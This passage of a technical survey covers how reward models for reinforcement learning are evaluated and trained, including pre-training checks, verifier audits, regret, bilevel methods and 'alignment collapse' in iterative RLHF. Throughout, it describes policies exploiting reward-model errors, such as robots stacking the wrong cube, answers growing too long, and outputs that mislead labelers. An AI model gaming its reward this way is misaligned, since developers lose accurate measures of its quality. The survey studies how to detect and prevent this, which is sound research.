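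Developers can therefore run a check before training by scoring the initial policy's attempts, labeling their outcomes, and seeing whether any bad outcome scores above the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies and predicted the result correctly in all of them, making seven of the predictions in advance. Three of the studies used Robometer to train a robot to stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby, each with a different arrangement of the cubes. The check predicted trouble in only one of these three. In that study, training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it eliminated wrong-cube stacks.

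The check used 120 to 512 attempts, against 5,040 for one training run. Its results also led the researchers to re-render the images with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, so the robot got no reward for moving the wrong drawer. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The main limitation is that someone has to think of a bad outcome before they can label it. This is easier with drawers than with a language model's answers, where people may not have listed the failures that matter.

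### Audits that get worse as the policy improves

Testing a reward model on the current policy's outputs seems like an obvious safeguard, but the results can mislead. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks with two requirements, such as a math answer that must be correct and appear in a box. A verifier scores only one requirement, in this case the box. Developers audit it by checking whether its scores separate fully successful answers from failures. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already have the box. Then

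$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with answers that lack the box, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares them with boxed answers that are wrong. A perfect box verifier has $A_{\text{own}}=1$. It gives all boxed answers the same score, so $A_{\text{cross}}=0.5$ and its AUC is $1-q/2$.

On school mathematics problems, training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96 because the policy learned to use the box. The audit score of a perfect verifier therefore fell from 0.92 to 0.52, although the verifier had not changed. In an engine-design task with $q=0.97$, the audit even ranked a perfect verifier below an imperfect one whose scores also contained a little information about the other requirement.

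Acting on such an audit can make the verifier worse. In a task of writing programs to process heart recordings, the verifier checked whether a program met limits on time and memory. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on the improved policy's outputs, using overall success as the label. Its AUC for judging whether programs met the limits, measured on the original policy's outputs, fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91 across four settings. Retraining with the correct labels preserved the AUC in three settings, but in the fourth it fell to 0.765 because the new outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding outputs from the original policy to the training data kept the AUC at 1.00 in all four.

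The verifiers in the retraining experiment were small, so the size of the damage may not carry over to large reward models. The formula for the audit score is exact for a verifier of any size. It also shows why a proper audit needs more labeled failures as $q$ rises. Finding 100 answers without the box takes about 120 labeled failures when $q$ is 0.16 and 2,500 when it is 0.96.

### What an evaluation modeled on regret would measure

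A direct evaluation would train a policy on the reward model and compare its true value with that of the best policy within reach. If $T(\pi_0, r)$ is the policy that a training algorithm $T$ produces from the initial policy $\pi_0$ and the reward model $r$, then

$$\text{Regret}(r) = \max_{\text{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)\le K} J(\pi) \;-\; J\left(T(\pi_0,r)\right)$$

Here $K$ limits how far the policy may move. Wen and colleagues use a version of this definition, divided by the range between the best and worst policies within the limit. Nobody can compute the best policy for a real language model, so they replaced it with a policy trained on the ground truth. This substitute is imperfect because early in training, a policy trained on a proxy can improve faster than one trained on the ground truth, which makes the proxy's regret appear negative.

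The result depends on the policy, the algorithm and the length of training as well as the reward model, so a leaderboard with one number per reward model would omit most of these factors. The result also depends on what $J$ measures. In the drawer experiment, training on Robometer lowered success by only 3.7 points compared with training on the simulator's record. The regret would look small unless $J$ scored opening the wrong drawer lower than opening nothing.

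The experiment with 13 reward models shows how much work it takes to compare them by training policies. It trained four policies against each reward model three times, for a total of 156 runs, each on two to four high-end GPUs. Each run was then scored on ten outputs for each of 500 prompts, or 780,000 outputs in all. A stand-in reward model can do this scoring, but people would have to make 78,000 judgments even if they compared only one output per prompt with the initial policy's. The runs have to be repeated because results can vary widely. When Shang and colleagues trained the smaller Llama policy against InternLM2 on another dataset, the average change in true reward was −0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.92 over three runs.

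*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a problem that more computing power cannot solve. Developers normally use human approval both to train the reward model and to judge the policy, so the evaluation can miss errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Avoiding this requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the same judgments, such as the simulator's record of which drawer opened.

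## Training reward models through the policies they produce

A developer who can judge a reward model by the policy it produces could, in principle, also train the reward model on that judgment. Decision-focused learning would then mean adjusting the reward model's scores until the policy optimized against them has a high true value. Doing this by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in the scores changes the trained policy, and how good the changed policy is.

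### Reinforcement learning as the solver

Wang, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, worked this out for small decision problems outside language. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In their setting, some of the rewards or probabilities are missing, and a model with weights $w$ predicts them from features. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy $\pi^*$ for the predicted values $\theta$, and the developer estimates how well that policy would do in the real process. By the chain rule,

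$$\frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{d\pi^*}\cdot\frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dw}$$

The middle factor comes from the same reasoning as the gradient of a smoothed solver. Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in the predicted process. Its gradient is zero at the best policy, and when $\theta$ changes slightly, the policy has to move so that the gradient stays zero. This gives

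$$\frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\pi} J_\theta(\pi^*)\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J_\theta(\pi^*)$$

For a policy with a million parameters, the matrix to invert has $10^{12}$ entries. Wang and colleagues approximate it by a multiple of the identity plus a correction built from simulated runs of the predicted process. With 100 runs, this leaves only a 100-by-100 matrix to invert.

The method estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of an earlier policy's behavior, without a simulator of the real process. It weights each recorded run by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old one would. The estimate is unreliable if a few runs have most of the total weight, so the method subtracts a penalty that grows as the effective number of runs shrinks.

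The tests covered a 5-by-5 grid with unknown rewards and hidden cliffs, a ranger searching 20 sites for poachers' snares, and a health worker who visits one of five tuberculosis patients each day. The table shows average estimated performance on new problems over 30 runs. One of the two decision-focused versions defines the best policy by its expected reward, and the other uses the Bellman equation.

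| Problem, and the recorded behavior | Two-stage | Decision-focused, expected reward | Decision-focused, Bellman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −12.0 ± 1.3 | −11.2 ± 1.2 | −11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Grid, near-optimal | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Snares, random | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Snares, near-optimal | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tuberculosis, random | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 38.6 ± 1.6 |
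| Tuberculosis, near-optimal | 38.7 ± 1.6 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

Decision-focused training is ahead in every row, but most of the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The grid problem is the closest to learning a reward model because it is the only one with missing rewards, but its results are among the less certain. On the snare problem with random behavior, a cruder approximation of the matrix did worse than two-stage training. The method also includes an ordinary prediction loss with a weight of 0.1, so these results don't show how well pure decision training works.

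### The gradient for a language model

With a KL penalty, the calculation is much simpler. For one prompt, the best policy $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $q(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/b}$, where $q$ is the reference policy, $\hat r$ the score and $b$ the strength of the penalty. If $r$ is the true reward and $V$ the policy's average true reward, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \hat r(y)} = \frac{1}{b}\,\pi^*(y)\left(r(y)-V\right)$$

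The table applies this to the case with three outputs, at $b=1$.

| Output | Score | True reward | Policy's probability | Gradient for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | +0.18 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

Training would correct the error that matters by lowering the third output's score. It would also keep raising the second output's score, which is already correct. Doubling correct scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, which raises the true value in this case from 0.210 to 0.424. A reward model trained only on the policy's true value would therefore inflate its scores until the KL penalty no longer restrained the policy. Subtracting the same penalty from the outer objective prevents this, because the best policy is then the one that correct scores produce. Both conclusions follow from the algebra and are not experimental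 findings.

The formula has the same form as the rate at which policy gradient training changes a policy's logits, except that the true reward replaces the proxy. If the reward model can assign any score to any output, training it this way amounts to training the policy directly on the true reward. A developer who knew the true reward of every output could do that without a reward model. Training a reward model this way makes sense only if it can generalize from a limited number of judgments to outputs that nobody has judged.

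### The reward model as leader

Researchers describe such nested problems as a game between a leader, who moves first and anticipates the response, and a follower, who responds as well as possible. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, make the reward model the leader. With $\nu$ as its parameters and $\theta$ now as the policy's, the problem is

$$\max_{\nu}\; G(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\nu)$$

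The inner problem is ordinary policy optimization on the reward $\nu$. In the version for human feedback, $G$ is the average log probability that the reward model assigns to people's choices between pairs of the policy's own trajectories. Earlier methods also collected labels on the policy's behavior, but their gradients omitted the term for how changing the reward model changes which pairs people see. PARL adds this term, using the same kind of matrix inverse as Wang and colleagues. On simulated robot tasks, it needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods, but the experiments did not include language models.

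$G$ measures the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs, not the policy's value. It deals with poor coverage, but training could exploit the fact that a reward model can also raise $G$ by steering the policy toward pairs that are easy to judge. For example, suppose two outputs have true rewards of 4 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference policy, and the KL penalty has strength 1.

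| Predicted gap between the outputs | How often the policy gives the worse one | Average log probability of people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 1.8% | −0.67 |
| 1.2 | 23% | −0.55 |

When the policy almost always gives the better output, nearly every pair contains two identical outputs, and people choose between them at random. Understating the reward gap between the better and worse outputs keeps the worse one in the data and makes more of the choices predictable. The objective is highest at a gap of about 1.2. This is an inference from the formula, and it applies only if training follows the full gradient. If training treats each batch of pairs as fixed, the reward model learns the correct gap. PARL also allows a regularizer on the reward parameters, which could limit the effect.

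Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study a method called SAIL that removes the inner problem altogether. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$\hat r(y) = b\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{q(y)} + b\log Z$$

and the last term cancels when comparing two outputs. The policy can therefore serve as its own reward model, and a single training run replaces the nested one. People, or a stand-in for them, label pairs of current outputs, and training raises the log probability of those labels.

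Wu and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, this objective is guaranteed to have a single peak only near the starting point. They add a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, the reverse of the usual direction, and prove that a strong enough penalty gives a single peak throughout the permitted region. They report better results than plain SAIL on robot control and language-model tasks. But reaching the peak is useful only if it is a good policy. For the two outputs above, plain SAIL's objective is exactly the one in the table, so its peak is a policy that gives the worse output 23% of the time.

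### Penalties in place of matrix inverses

Another group of methods avoids second derivatives by letting the policy be less than optimal for the current reward and subtracting a multiple of the shortfall from the outer objective. With a KL penalty, the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ relative to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is $b\,\text{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$, and its derivative with respect to the score of $y$ is $\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)$. The developer trains two policies, one on the reward alone and one on the reward combined with the outer objective. The reward update then raises the scores of outputs that the second policy produces more often than the first, and lowers the others.

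Most earlier methods of this kind solve the inner problem almost completely before each reward update. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, update the reward and the policy together in one loop. They add an entropy bonus that makes the inner problem easier, then gradually remove it. Their bound on the number of samples is proportional to $\epsilon^{-3}$ if the bonus stays and $\epsilon^{-10}$ if it fades out, where $\epsilon$ is the target for the squared gradient of the outer objective. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 1,024. The method did better than comparable ones on a grid world and on training a small language model to write happy tweets. Training is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero, and the reward at that point may not be the best one.

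A bilevel method can also use a dataset of good outputs as its ground truth. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) choose the reward so that a model trained on it by policy gradient assigns a high likelihood to real data. In one dimension, suppose the reward is $-u(\hat y-y)^2$, where $y$ is the recorded value and $\hat y$ the model's output, and training adds $\lambda$ times the entropy of the outputs. The trained model's outputs then have variance $\lambda/2u$. The likelihood is highest when this equals the variance $\sigma^2$ of the data, so the best weight is $u=\lambda/2\sigma^2$, which penalizes deviations less when the data are noisier. They applied the method to classifying tabular data and to learning models for planning. The method requires examples of good outputs, which developers often lack for tasks where they rely on people's comparisons.

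### The policy as leader

In practice, developers often alternate between the two models. They train the policy, collect comparisons of its new outputs, retrain the reward model on them and repeat. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as the leader and the retrained reward model as the follower. If $\varphi^*(\theta)$ stands for the reward model's parameters after retraining on the outputs of policy $\theta$, the full gradient of the policy's objective is

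$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}\cdot\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, as if the reward model would never change. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term.

Suppose an answer of $\ell$ pages has a true value of $4\ell-\ell^2$, which is highest at two pages. The reward model can only learn a score proportional to length, $w\ell$. After each round, it fits the true value of the current answers exactly, so $w=4-\ell$, where $\ell$ is their current length.

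| Pages | True value | Ordinary gradient, $w$ | Steering term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The ordinary gradient stays positive until the answers are four pages long and worth nothing. Each retraining corrects the score of the current answers, but the retrained model still scores longer answers higher. The full gradient also accounts for how longer answers will lower $w$, and it reaches zero at two pages.

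Gauthier and colleagues call the general failure "alignment collapse". The policy exploits an error in the reward model, which then learns mainly from the outputs that exploit it. In some cases this reinforces the error. In others, retraining corrects the error only after the policy has moved to another region where the scores are wrong.

They show that following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary training on a corrected reward:

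$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\varphi^*}(x,y) - \bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\varphi \ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is now the reward model's loss on the output, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score over the policy's outputs. If the reward model trains on squared error, a simplified version of the correction is

$$-\left(r_\varphi(x,y)-r(x,y)\right)\lVert\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(x,y)\rVert^2$$

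Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) adds a multiple of a correction term to the score. The correction lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones.

The leader's objective is still the score after retraining. In the example, this score matches the true value only because the reward model fits the current answers exactly. If labelers can be misled, the same term gives a bonus to outputs that cause the reward model to learn mistakenly high scores. Foresight therefore helps only to the extent that the new labels are accurate and the reward model can learn from them.

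### Experiments with foresighted policies

In the first test, the true value was a known function of ten numbers, and the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Under standard retraining, the policy moved toward the best point and then drifted away. With the simplified correction, it ended close to the best point. However, the correction contains the true reward $r$, so the policy was trained partly on $r$, which the standard method never received.

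In two further tests on the standard method, replacing the reward model with one that had 256 units per layer largely eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping all past data. Keeping only the last 1, 50 or 500 samples did not reliably help. Likewise, in the length example, a reward model that could learn a curve and still had the one-page and two-page answers in its data would learn that answers can be too long. A developer may therefore be able to prevent much of the problem without any foresight.

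Gauthier and colleagues propose a version for real use, called lookahead, that doesn't need the true reward. It compares the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an output's score, the output was probably overrated. They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, the method picked one, and the policy trained on it. A larger language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers.

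| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the truth vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| FPO using the truth vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The evidence for lookahead is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training runs also used a single random seed. The estimated error had the right sign for 93% of the answers checked, so the gap between the two versions probably comes more from the size of the corrections than from their direction.

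This experiment used a frozen copy of the same Llama model as a stand-in for the truth, rating each answer by how predictable the text was to that copy. A correction based on that rating pulls the policy toward text the starting model would have written, much as a KL penalty does. None of the three comparisons includes the starting model, so some of the 63% may come from changing the policy less.

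### Where the truth comes from

In the formula for a language model, the gradient for each score depends on the true reward $r(y)$, weighted by how often the policy produces $y$. The developer therefore needs the true rewards of the outputs the policy produces, and those outputs change during training. The methods differ most in where these rewards come from.

| Work | What training improves | Source of truth |
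|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Estimated value of the policy | Reweighted records of an earlier policy |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Prediction of choices between the policy's trajectories | New preference labels |
| Wu and colleagues | The same, with the policy as its own reward model | New preference labels |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Score after retraining | A known formula or a frozen language model |
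| Benechehab and colleagues | Likelihood of real data | Recorded outputs |
| Huang and colleagues | Agreement with the reward model's own ranking | None beyond the original reward model |

Reweighting old records is unlikely to work for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If each token's squared weight averages 1.05 and the tokens are independent, 100,000 recorded answers of 100 tokens provide about as much information as 760 answers sampled from the new policy. If the answers have 500 tokens, they provide less information than a single new sample.

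New labels work better because the policy's own samples show the error more often. In the three-output case, the bad output appears in only about 2% of pairs sampled from the reference policy but in 28% of pairs from the policy trained at $b=1$. People would soon notice it if they could recognize that it is bad. If they instead rated it at 2, the gradient for its score would change from −0.15 to +0.23, and training would make the error worse.

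A similar problem arises in decision-focused learning when drivers record costs only for the route they took. Benslimane and colleagues combine a noisy gradient from the observed cost with one from an auxiliary model of all the costs, and they also test each gradient separately. The table shows cumulative regret relative to the combined method.

| Training signal | Choosing 2 of 15 items | Shortest path | Pricing | Energy scheduling |
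|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed total cost only | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Auxiliary model only | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, with the cost of each chosen part observed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from the auxiliary model, which trains on squared error. When the true values are only partly known, decision-focused learning thus depends on estimates trained for accuracy. The counterpart for language models would be a second reward model that supplies the missing rewards, and training could exploit that model's errors too.

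Benslimane and colleagues identify three conditions under which their auxiliary model's estimates converge. The true average costs must not depend on the policy, the model must be able to represent them, and the decisions must vary enough to reveal all the relevant costs. No experiment has established how far these conditions hold for language models, but the second and third look doubtful. The length example violates the second, and a policy that settles on a narrow style of answer violates the third. Estimation is also easier in routing because a trip's time is the sum of the times on its roads, so one trip gives information about many other routes. No comparable formula is known for the quality of an answer.

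A reward model can also change during training without any new information. Huang and colleagues retrain the reward model on pairs ranked by its own scores. As the policy's answers become more alike, their scores bunch together, so the method adds a loss that spreads the scores apart. Spreading the scores may speed up learning, because low reward variance slows training, but it also makes the reward model more confident without more evidence about which answers are better.

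### Reward models that work only with their own policy

A reward model trained through one policy may be of little use for training another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward model together, using artificial preferences based on a known true reward. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new policy from scratch, and measured the new policy's true reward.

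One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons collected over 50 rounds, but the total training time of the original policy varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original policy but led to worse performance in new policies trained with the resulting reward model. McKinney and colleagues suggest that when the original policy is well trained, the comparisons mostly show good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. Ranking these reward models by how well their original policies performed would have put them in the wrong order.

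In a second task, a grid with two rooms, the original policy stayed in the room with the reward, and the reward model gave some places in the other room high scores for no reason. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned nearly nothing. With an average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original, although the originals hardly changed. In a third task, a small room with one goal, longer training did no harm.

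The earlier *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a similar weakness by examining what a reward model had learned. In a simple grid world, the model's scores closely matched the true reward on the training data but depended on different features. An agent following the model's scores in a changed environment would have gone to an object that destroys the goal. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves more generally that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret.

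McKinney and colleagues fitted their reward models with the ordinary preference loss, so their results don't show whether training through the policy would make reuse harder. The gradient formula gives a reason to expect that it would. The gradient for an output's score is proportional to the policy's probability of producing that output, so training doesn't correct errors on outputs the policy almost never produces. Suppose a worthless output has a score of 5, all the others score about 0, and $b=1$. If the reference policy produces the bad output once in a million answers, the trained policy produces it about 0.015% of the time, and the error hardly affects the decision loss. If the same reward model is reused with a reference policy that produces the bad output 1% of the time, the trained policy produces it 60% of the time.

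This may not matter to a developer who needs only one policy and can discard the reward model afterwards. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method is really a way of learning a policy. But developers reuse reward models, and many train new policies on public ones. For them, the experiments suggest keeping comparisons from early in training, when the policy still behaved badly, and testing the frozen reward model on a policy with a different starting point. Keeping some prediction loss, as Wang and colleagues do, may also help because this loss penalizes errors on every recorded output, whether or not the current policy would produce it.
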